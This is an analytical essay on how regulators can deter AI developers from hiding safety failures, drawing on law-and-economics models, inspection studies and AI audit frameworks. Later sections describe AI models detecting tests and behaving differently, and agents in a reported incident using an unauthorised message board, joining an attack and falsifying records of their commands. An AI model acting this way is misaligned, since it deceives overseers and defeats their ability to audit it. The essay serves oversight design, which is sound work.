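Kaplow and Shavell asked how large R should be. In their model, an offender who confesses pays a fixed penalty, and one who stays silent pays a larger penalty with some probability. Offenders confess whenever the fixed penalty is no greater than the expected penalty for silence. If the authority sets the two equal, every offender confesses, but offending is no more attractive than before because the average penalty is the same. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess, and offenders no longer risk the larger penalty.

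In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders lose nothing by confessing except the penalty. A frontier developer also loses D, so R, the penalty for a reported failure, has to be lower. Suppose F is $150 million, which makes the expected penalty for hiding about $70 million. Kaplow and Shavell's rule would set R at $70 million. But reporting also costs Larch $50 million in delay and repairs, so R can be at most $20 million. If F is only $100 million, the expected penalty is less than $47 million, and Larch would hide the failure even if R were zero. The regulator would have to pay Larch more than $3 million to come forward.

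Forgiving reported failures completely can weaken the incentive to prevent them. With F at $150 million, a failure costs Larch $70 million on average if hiding it is the only option, but $50 million if Larch can report it without penalty. Penalty-free reporting therefore gives Larch $20 million less reason to prevent the failure. Setting R at $20 million removes this difference. In practice, a regulator can't know q or D well enough to set R so precisely. For rare but serious dangers, it is probably better to set R too low than too high, because a reported failure can at least be repaired.

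The discount also has to depend on what the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and small once they have built a case. For Larch, this would mean generous terms before any audit and much less generous ones after the auditor has asked for the test logs. Otherwise the vice-president could hide the result, wait to see whether anyone came close to finding it, and then report it on the same terms.

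Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people fail to confess even under such schemes. The discount may be too small, offenders may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, or they may not realise that they have broken a rule. Some know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. This last group is a particular worry here, because a general discount reflects the average q, so the developers whose failures are best hidden have the least reason to accept it. The vice-president, for example, knows that only three other people have seen the result.

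### Choosing not to know

So far Larch has already run the test. Deliberate ignorance would let it avoid both disclosure and the penalty for concealment.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that when testing costs nothing, sellers avoid it only if the law makes them disclose the results. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers expect a seller with a good result to publish it, so they take silence as a sign of a bad one. A seller can't persuade them that it never tested, so it does better to test and publish. Once disclosure is mandatory, silence from a law-abiding seller means that it has no results. Buyers then assume average quality, and the seller can skip testing without being suspected of hiding a bad result.

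*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that testing is costly and that the cost differs between firms. Buyers who see no result can't tell whether a firm never tested or is hiding a bad result, so a firm with a bad result can keep quiet. Testing is more attractive when firms can disclose good results and hide bad ones. A duty to disclose stops them from hiding bad results, so they test less.

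A penalty high enough to make a developer disclose a bad test result can also deter it from running the test. Suppose that a safety test costs Larch $2 million. There is a 70% chance of a good result, which would bring in $20 million from reassured customers, and a 30% chance of a bad one, which would cost $50 million to disclose. If Larch can hide a bad result without risk, the test is worth (0.7 × 20) − 2, or $12 million on average. Now add a $60 million penalty for concealment, which Larch would have to pay with probability q = 0.47. Larch would still hide a bad result, because the expected penalty of $28 million is less than the cost of disclosure, and the test is still worth about $3.6 million. If the penalty rises to $120 million, Larch would disclose a bad result, but the test would then lose $3 million on average, so Larch doesn't run it.

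Polinsky and Shavell show that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society. In their model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that firms test more and so produce more good news, but good news is worth less to the public when the danger is a model that helps people attack power stations. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that sellers should have to disclose, because the freedom to stay silent gives them too much reason to acquire information. However, Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out one benefit of voluntary disclosure, because its firms can't make their products safer after a bad result. Larch could repair its model quietly, and a hidden test followed by a repair is better than no test.

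The size of the penalty also affects what customers infer from silence. In the model in *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016), the risk of being sued for hiding bad news leads firms to publish less good news. When hiding bad news is risky, investors take silence as a good sign, so firms have less need to reassure them. In the model, stricter law may still be an efficient way to increase disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), sellers who must compensate buyers for what they hid disclose less often when the damages or the chance of detection go up. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something sold without disclosure. A fine paid to the state would avoid this effect because buyers would receive none of it.

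Liability for harm can also make it expensive for a company not to know about a danger. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was and whether or not it knew about the danger. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that this gives companies the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. The incentive is much weaker when the harm exceeds the company's assets, because the company would not pay for the excess.

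The most direct remedy is to require the test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but regulators rarely know enough for that. American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for heavier riders. A rule requiring Larch to test single requests would have had the same gap, because Larch's model failed only in long conversations. *Test Design*, a paper on sellers who choose both the test and whether to publish the result, points to another weakness. Very simple tests are likely to yield a result, but the result may tell buyers little. A developer required to run some test can choose one it expects to pass.

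*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI models, describes the harm such a gap once caused. In 1937 an American company checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and shipped 633 crates of it. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

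The proposal would apply the same principle to AI. A regulator would set requirements for each model, and the developer would plan experiments to meet them and could not release the model until it had passed. This changes Larch's incentives, because an untested model would earn nothing from customers. Larch could still use an untested model internally, however. *Certified Safe* lists this kind of unapproved deployment among the main challenges, since the developer would benefit from the model without asking anyone's permission.

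### When inspectors respond to the fine

Becker's condition treats the chance of an audit as independent of the developer's decision. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether someone takes an umbrella, but police choose where to patrol partly by where they expect people to speed.

A simple inspection game shows why this matters. The game leaves out employees and assumes that an audit always finds a hidden failure. Disclosure costs Larch $50 million, and the penalty for concealment is $100 million. An audit costs the regulator $1 million, and the regulator values catching a hidden failure at $5 million. If Larch always hid its failures, the regulator would always audit, and Larch would do better to disclose. But if Larch always disclosed, the regulator would stop auditing, and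 Larch would do better to hide. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

Larch is indifferent between hiding and disclosing a failure when the chance of an audit times $100 million equals $50 million, so the regulator audits half the time. The regulator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the chance of concealment times $5 million equals $1 million, so Larch hides 20% of its failures. If the penalty doubles to $200 million, the regulator needs to audit only a quarter of the time to keep Larch indifferent, but Larch still hides 20%. Halving the cost of an audit would cut concealment to 10%, because auditing would be worthwhile even against a developer that seldom hid anything.

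In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), an exchange between Tsebelis and two political scientists, William Bianco objected that the set-up should have the two sides meet repeatedly, not just once. This objection matters for frontier AI because a regulator will deal with the same few developers for years. The regulator may keep auditing even when a single audit isn't worth the money, so that developers expect the next one.

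The result also depends on how much the regulator gains from catching a hidden failure. If that gain grew in proportion to the fine, doubling the fine would raise it to $10 million and cut concealment to 10%. But paying inspectors more may not always help. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* shows that when an inspector commits to a policy before the other side chooses, larger rewards for the inspector lead to more offending.

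Tsebelis's argument is weakest where the regulator cannot cut back on audits. If a statute required an audit of every frontier model each year, a higher fine could not reduce the number of audits, so it would deter developers from hiding failures, as Becker argued. The regulator could still make each audit less thorough, which is harder for a legislature to notice. The legislature should therefore fix the number, depth and budget of audits when it sets the fine.

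### Closer scrutiny for past offenders

If the law caps the fine F and the regulator can't afford more audits, it can still choose whom to audit. Winston Harrington proposed a model of pollution enforcement in 1988 to help explain why many firms comply even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In the model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one much more often. If it catches a firm in the lightly inspected group breaking the rules, it moves that firm to the other group, and the firm can return only by complying. A firm in the lightly inspected group therefore risks more frequent inspections as well as a fine if it breaks the rules.

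A period of close scrutiny would cost Larch an amount L, in staff time, slower releases and fewer chances to hide later failures. Larch therefore hides a failure when q × (F + L) < D + R. If the law caps the fine at $80 million, q is 0.47 and D is $50 million, the fine alone is too small to make disclosure pay, since F would have to exceed $107 million. But if close scrutiny would cost Larch more than $27 million, disclosure pays without the regulator raising the fine or auditing anyone else more often.

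The approach suits pollution better than frontier AI. It saves the most when inspectors have to cover thousands of plants, whereas a regulator of frontier AI could watch every developer closely. It also tolerates violations by firms in the lightly inspected group, because the regulator can catch them later and move them out of that group. That may be acceptable for a small discharge into a river, but the first failure that a trusted developer hides could be the most dangerous one.

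Targeting can also undo the discount for honesty. If reporting the twelfth set moves Larch into the heavily inspected group, L becomes part of the cost of reporting, and the condition for hiding to pay becomes q × (F + L) < D + R + L. Since q is less than one, L adds more to the cost of reporting than to the expected cost of hiding, so the threat of extra inspections makes hiding more attractive. To avoid this, the regulator would have to reserve the extra audits for failures discovered by other means, and limit its follow-up on a reported failure to checking the repair.

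## Do more frequent inspections make companies safer or only more careful about being seen?

More frequent audits give Larch more reason to disclose a failure, but Larch could also respond by behaving well only when and where the auditors look. To tell these responses apart, researchers need a measure of safety that doesn't come from the inspectors. Studies have used injuries for workplaces, satellite readings for air pollution and deaths for hospitals.

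### Injuries after an inspection

Inspectors tend to visit workplaces where something has gone wrong, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces can make inspections look useless or even harmful. California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

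The average cost of a recorded injury fell by about 19% (0.74 / 0.91 is about 0.81), which suggests that the firms really became safer. If inspections had only led managers to press workers not to report minor accidents, the injuries still on record would have been the more serious ones, and their average cost would have risen. This isn't conclusive, because a few very expensive injuries can change the total cost a lot.

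The study covered only single-plant firms, according to a summary by Harvard D3 (2012), a research institute. It therefore can't show whether a company with many sites would improve all of them or only the one the inspector saw. A frontier developer with several models and dozens of teams could likewise make improvements across all of them or only where inspectors looked.

A later study of federal inspections found an effect of similar size. OSHA had a programme for inspecting the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. OSHA chose some of these workplaces for inspection at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented an average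 of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. This was a 9% reduction, which implies that a typical workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that time.

An effect measured over five years is hard to explain as good behaviour in front of an inspector. It probably lasts because many safety improvements are easier to keep than to undo. Once a factory has bolted a guard onto a machine, for example, it gains little by taking the guard off. However, both studies compare workplaces that the agency chose for a visit with workplaces that it did not, so neither measures what a second or third visit in the same year would add.

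### What a press release can do

One inspection can also change the behaviour of companies the inspector never visits. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces fined at least $40,000 for breaking safety rules, according to a talk by Johnson (2022). A workplace fined $41,000 probably resembles one fined $39,000, but only the first got a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to isolate the effect of the publicity.

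After a press release, other workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. Talking Biz News (2020) reported a 73% improvement in compliance. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The evidence suggested that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers.

Johnson could observe compliance only at workplaces that OSHA inspected. If a press release changed which workplaces OSHA later inspected, the comparison could be biased. Johnson examines this problem in an appendix, and the fall in injuries makes this bias less likely to explain the whole result. The effect may have weakened since then because unions have declined and local newspapers are struggling, as the American Economic Association notes in its summary of the study.

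Publicity increases the effect of an inspection, but OSHA still needs inspectors despite the figure of 210. Each press release depended on an inspection that had found serious violations.

The effect could be smaller for frontier AI because there are few developers to read about each other's penalties. But skilled AI researchers can easily find other jobs, so developers have good reason to worry about how their staff will react. Publicity would also need to distinguish failures that a developer hid from those it reported. If Larch expects the same headlines either way, publicity makes hiding more attractive, just as extra inspections after an honest report would.

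### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The most direct test of inspection frequency took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments. The inspectors worked for the government. A separate experiment in Gujarat studied private auditors and who pays them.

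In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the treated plants as the others, and more than twice as likely to cite them for violations. But the plants complied with the pollution standards only slightly more than before, so judging the extra inspections by the number of visits and citations would have made them look more successful than they were.

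Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections did so little because the regulator had to assign them at random. When it could choose, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while the worst might receive ten. The regulator also reserved most of its costly penalties for extreme polluters, which random visits were less likely to reach. The researchers estimated that the average extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

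Becker's model would predict this, because doubling the chance of detection adds little deterrence when an ordinary violation carries almost no penalty. The same would happen if an AI regulator audited often but fined companies only for catastrophes. The regulator would cite Larch for its twelfth set, and Larch could accept the citation without changing its behavior.

Targeting therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of visits. In simulations based on the Gujarat data, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson, Levine and Toffel used machine learning to predict where an OSHA inspection would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Both gains come from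 models of what would have happened, so they are less certain than the measured effects of the random inspections.

A regulator can only target inspections well if it knows where the problems are. The Gujarat regulator's targeting worked better than random selection even though its information on pollution was poor, and Duflo and colleagues found that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. An AI regulator would get much of its information from developers, and those that look safe in their own reports would attract fewer audits. Some random audits are therefore probably worth keeping. Even the developers that look safest would then still face the threat of an audit, and the regulator could check whether those it hasn't been auditing are as safe as they appear.

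### A monitor that runs one day in six

US air monitoring shows what happens when everyone knows the date of the next check. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in the air, and state and local governments run the monitors. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to fetch and analyse, so to save money the EPA allowed some sites to run only one day in six, on dates it published in advance. If an area exceeded the limits, its factories faced stricter rules and its government could lose federal highway money.

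In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution stayed level on the five unmonitored days and was 1.6% lower on average on the sixth, when the monitors ran. Nothing in the weather or the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause.

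Zou then looked for the gap where nobody would have had a reason to create one. It did not appear around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that measured other pollutants, mostly on the same calendar, but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites where the authorities retired a monitor, the gap was about 2.1% before the retirement and disappeared afterwards.

The retired monitors also show that the gap came from cleaner air on monitored days rather than from polluters shifting emissions to the other five. When a monitor was retired, pollution rose on the days it would have run and hardly changed on the rest. The schedule therefore reduced pollution overall, but if pollution falls by 1.6% on one day in six, the average falls by only about 0.27%. The official record would show a 1.6% drop, six times the real improvement.

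The gap was largest, at more than 7%, when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and it vanished when recent air had been good. Individual factories would rarely have seen those monthly readings, so Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the response. Local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. The gap also tended to be large in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which usually run well below capacity and can move work from one day to another.

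More frequent monitoring appeared to solve most of the problem. At sites that measured one day in three, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. He warns that those sites were still open to manipulation, because he found a response around sites far from any daily monitor. Measuring every day cost about $41,000 a year per site, about twice the $21,000 for measuring one day in six.

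A later government study, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), is less encouraging. It found that from 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher when monitors that ran one day in three were off. The results for monitors that ran one day in six were inconclusive. A separate check of 423 part-time monitors found significantly worse air at 151 of them when they were off, and at only 17 when they were on.

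Zou's estimates deserve more weight because he could rule out more alternative explanations. The inspector general's comparison did not adjust for weather or season, or exclude wildfires. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it didn't share them with the inspector general. Even so, the disagreement makes it unsafe to assume that doubling the frequency of a predictable check will end the gaming. The EPA has since taken a simpler precaution and stopped posting the calendar online.

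Even constant monitoring can fail if the company sees the readings. In 2017 Texas gave one company air-quality data at five-minute intervals. According to a media report that the inspector general cites, the company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor detected less pollution. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

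### Inspections without warning

Inspectors can keep a company from preparing for a known date by arriving unannounced. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in other weeks. The study covered 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, Healthcare Dive reported. Of patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, a difference of 18 deaths per 10,000 patients.

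The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% otherwise. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 0.38 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.03 to 0.74. The number of admissions and the length of stay didn't change significantly, so it isn't clear what the staff did differently.

Staff in these hospitals were more careful when they were being watched, and this did make patients safer, but only for a week. They could not prepare for an unannounced visit, but they could change their behaviour once the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors probably saw better care than patients usually received. Unannounced inspections of companies likewise don't guarantee that inspectors see normal practice.

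*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of surprise more directly, in an experiment that recruited 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. Each hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and assumed that the inspection would take place in the two days before it. The inspectors came at that time to eleven hospitals, and about three months earlier to the other twelve, which were chosen at random.

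The inspectors judged the hospitals on 113 indicators and made 16,202 usable assessments. The surprised hospitals met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out a difference of much more than 2.5 points. However, about 96% of assessments in both groups found full compliance, so even 2.5 points would have been a large increase in problems found.

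The Danish result is weaker evidence against surprise inspections than it looks, because the hospitals had little to gain by preparing. The organisers had agreed not to publish the results or use them in accreditation decisions. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected the inspectors may have done nothing to prepare. The trial shows that surprise adds little when nobody has a reason to cheat, but Larch's situation is rather different.

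Australia chose the opposite policy. *An empirical test of short notice surveys* describes a pilot in two accreditation programmes, in which short-notice visits gave a different accreditation result for a significant proportion of the organisations. According to the paper, the overall value of such visits was unproven. After a further trial in 2017, Australia still made short-notice assessments compulsory for all its hospitals.

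Surprise inspections probably matter most when the result has consequences and the company can improve quickly and relax afterwards. Both were true for air pollution, but in the Danish trial the results had no consequences. Surprise matters less when a problem would take months to hide or repair. For example, a factory with a dangerous layout will have the same layout with or without advance notice.

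### Auditing a model that keeps changing

None of these studies involved AI developers, so applying them to AI audits is an inference. Suppose Larch releases a new version of its model every six weeks, about nine a year, and an auditor tests the current version each January. Larch can give that version its most experienced testers and strictest safeguards, and do less for the other eight. The auditor would see one version in nine, on a date Larch knows, much as the air monitors ran one day in six on a public calendar.

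Suppose that an audit always finds a failure in the version it examines, that no employee speaks up, and that disclosing a failure costs Larch $50 million. A failure in one of the other eight versions has no chance of being found, so no fine would deter Larch from hiding it. If the auditor instead picked one of the nine versions at random, each failure would have a one-in-nine chance of being found, and a fine above $450 million would make disclosure cheaper, on average, than hiding the failure. If the auditor picked three versions at random, a fine above $150 million would be enough.

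The auditor would also have to avoid a fixed quota. If Larch knew it would have exactly one audit a year, then after an audit in February it would know that no more were coming that year. Giving every version a one-in-nine chance of an audit, regardless of earlier audits, would cost the same on average, and Larch could never rule out an audit of its next version.

The comparison with air monitors doesn't hold if Larch keeps good records, because an auditor in January can read the test logs from June, while nobody on the ground can measure last Tuesday's air. With the full logs, she could find the missing twelfth set even if Larch had replaced that version of the model months earlier. An annual audit of records therefore covers far more than an annual test of the current model, as long as Larch has to keep the logs and doesn't choose which ones she sees.

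Annual audits are slow to find failures, even with perfect records. If a failure begins at a random time, the next audit would be six months away on average with yearly audits, but only about six weeks away with quarterly ones, and the model could be in public use throughout. More frequent audits find failures sooner. That is the main benefit for an auditor with full access to the logs, but an auditor who can only test the current model would also find failures that she would otherwise never see.

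The benefit of an audit would last longer for some safeguards than for others. If an auditor persuades Larch to repair faulty logging software, Larch has little reason to break it again, and the repair may last for years, like the guard on the factory machine. But staff who review suspicious activity cost money every week, and Larch could reassign them the day after the auditor leaves. A regulator would have to check safeguards like staff review much more often, or measure them continuously. To allow continuous measurement, Larch could send the regulator a record of each test run and monitoring shift as it finishes, as long as Larch couldn't see which records would trigger a visit.

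## What access and independence do auditors need?

More frequent audits help only if the auditor can see the evidence and has no reason to overlook it. An auditor who visited Larch every week but read only its published safety report would confirm the same eleven sets of results each time and never learn of the twelfth.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Published documents let anyone compare what a developer promised with what it claims to have done. If Larch had promised in its safety rules to run a test using long conversations, and then reported no result, a reader could ask why. Larch made no such promise, so a reader has no grounds to object.

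An auditor who can query the model may find a failure that nobody at Larch has noticed. At the 15.5% rate that Larch's testers measured, twenty long conversations would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The hard part is thinking to try long conversations. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to versions with minimal safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have carried out the request. They also want developers to promise not to look at an auditor's questions or train on them without her consent, since Larch could otherwise train its model to pass the audit.

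Internal records, such as test logs, drafts, meeting minutes and accounts of computing use, can show who at Larch already knew about a failure. They are most useful when auditors can compare two records of the same work. Larch could delete the twelfth set from the test log, but the computing account would still show twelve jobs unless someone had altered that too. Records can also reveal a test that the team lead cancelled, if anybody wrote down the plan for it.

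Interviews help most when staff know something that nobody wrote down. Engineers who kept a test result to themselves might tell an auditor who asked in private, and a colleague might remember why a team lead cancelled a test. Interviews work only if staff believe they can speak safely.

An auditor with a continuing presence can use all these sources and also watch people make decisions. She might also learn something if people stop inviting her to certain meetings.

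The table gives a rough judgement of how far each kind of access helps with the four ways a failure can stay hidden.

| Access | Nobody noticed the failure | Managers avoided finding out | Staff kept quiet | Managers concealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Rarely helps | Helps if a promised test is missing | Doesn't help | Helps if documents conflict |
| Model queries | Helps most, with the right tests | Finds the failure but not the reason | Finds the failure but not the silence | Finds the failure but not the concealment |
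| Internal records | Helps if raw results survive | Helps if someone recorded the plan | Helps if staff saved the result | Helps most, if the records are complete |
| Staff interviews | Rarely helps | Helps if colleagues know the reason | Helps most, if staff feel safe | Helps, if staff feel safe |
| Continuing presence | Helps a little | Helps most | Helps as trust grows | Helps, and makes hiding harder |

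### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

The Volkswagen case shows that testing can fail badly when a product can detect the test. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

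More frequent laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Road measurements couldn't show why the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory, so the researchers had found the failure but didn't know it was being concealed. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that achieved little. It admitted the truth more than a year later, after regulators had repeated the tests and threatened not to approve its next models.

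AI models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them. An auditor therefore needs evidence from ordinary use as well as her own test results. For example, she could examine a random sample of real conversations with the users' personal details removed.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that combine these kinds of access. Each level adds to the access of the one below.

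An AAL-1 audit examines one system, usually over a few weeks. The auditor queries several versions of the model, switches some safeguards on and off, and reads a limited set of internal documents. She accepts most of what the company tells her. She can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but she can't detect intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level. At Larch, an AAL-1 auditor would find the weakness only if her own tests included long conversations.

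An AAL-2 audit takes at least several months. The auditor interviews staff in several departments, reads records of decisions and past incidents, and sees samples of the training and test logs. She repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model she is given is the one customers use. An auditor at this level can catch a company that publishes only its favourable results, so she might well catch Larch, but only if her sample includes the twelfth set. She also still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her.

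At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. She has full access to the models' internals and continuing access to internal messages about safety, and someone other than the developer has to pay her. She would probably find the vice-president's edit, but she could still miss an elaborate deception in which several people had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

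AAL-4 is for a company that will exploit every opportunity to cheat. Several teams that share no tools or staff would check each other's conclusions. They would use tamper-evident logs, examine the computer chips and make surprise visits. Employees could earn rewards for revealing undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms treaties and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

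Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. With very high uncertainty, they estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Even the top levels would cost far less than the $50 million that disclosure costs Larch, so expertise and technology are likelier obstacles than money. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from wider auditing. This is a reason to treat their recommendations with some caution, but the distinctions between levels are still useful.

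A higher level also covers more of the company. An auditor who correctly finds that a developer's main product is safe can still mislead the public if the developer is running a more dangerous model internally. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so an audit of its public products could have missed that model.

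### What METR could check at OpenAI

That figure comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is unusually open about the limits of the investigators' access. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

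On the first two visits, METR's team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in a draft report that this set might be incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Larch's auditor could similarly check the test log against the computing account, since it is much harder to leave something out of two separate records than out of one.

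METR could not verify OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. It saw no sign of redaction, but it had no direct access to the systems that stored the transcripts. It also could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, apparently in part because of resets to the agents' working environments. The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found places where an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. These were small, obvious experiments, and METR could not rule out subtler ones.

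The investigators also had far too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If each contained three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person would need about 100 working years to read them all. METR delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR didn't see the agents lie but wasn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

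The agreed scope was a more serious limit on what METR could learn about concealment. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May. The seven agreed questions covered the models and what they had done, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or how well the company had investigated it. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it reveals much less about what managers knew and when, which is where an investigation of concealment would have to start.

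### Inspectors who work at the plant

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had inspectors who live near nuclear plants and work inside them, normally at least two at each site. Its regulations require the operator to give these resident inspectors an office and let them move around the plant as freely as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. The inspectors can read the logs each morning, walk into the control room, and learn what normal operation looks like, so they can notice changes more easily than a visiting inspector could.

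Resident inspectors at nuclear plants risk growing close to the people they inspect. An inspector who sees the same managers every day for years may come to trust their explanations or hesitate to cause trouble for people she likes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bars its inspectors from owning shares in the companies they regulate, limits a posting to about seven years, and also sends inspectors from its regional offices. The drawback of rotating residents is that each new one has to learn the plant.

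Inspectors who are always on site can still miss a large problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a lining about a centimetre thick still held back the coolant. The hole had grown over several years while resident inspectors were working at the plant. The operator later accepted a $28 million penalty and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the plant's condition. The case doesn't show that the inspectors had become too friendly with the operator. They may have relied on its account of a part of the reactor they seldom saw, and an evaluator at an AI developer would have the same problem.

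### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has so far done more to keep the promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the most obvious difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

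METR may publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. The evaluators don't normally see customer data, details of how the models are built, or confidential exchanges with lawyers. The last exclusion could matter a great deal for detecting concealment, because a company deciding whether to disclose an incident will usually ask its lawyers.

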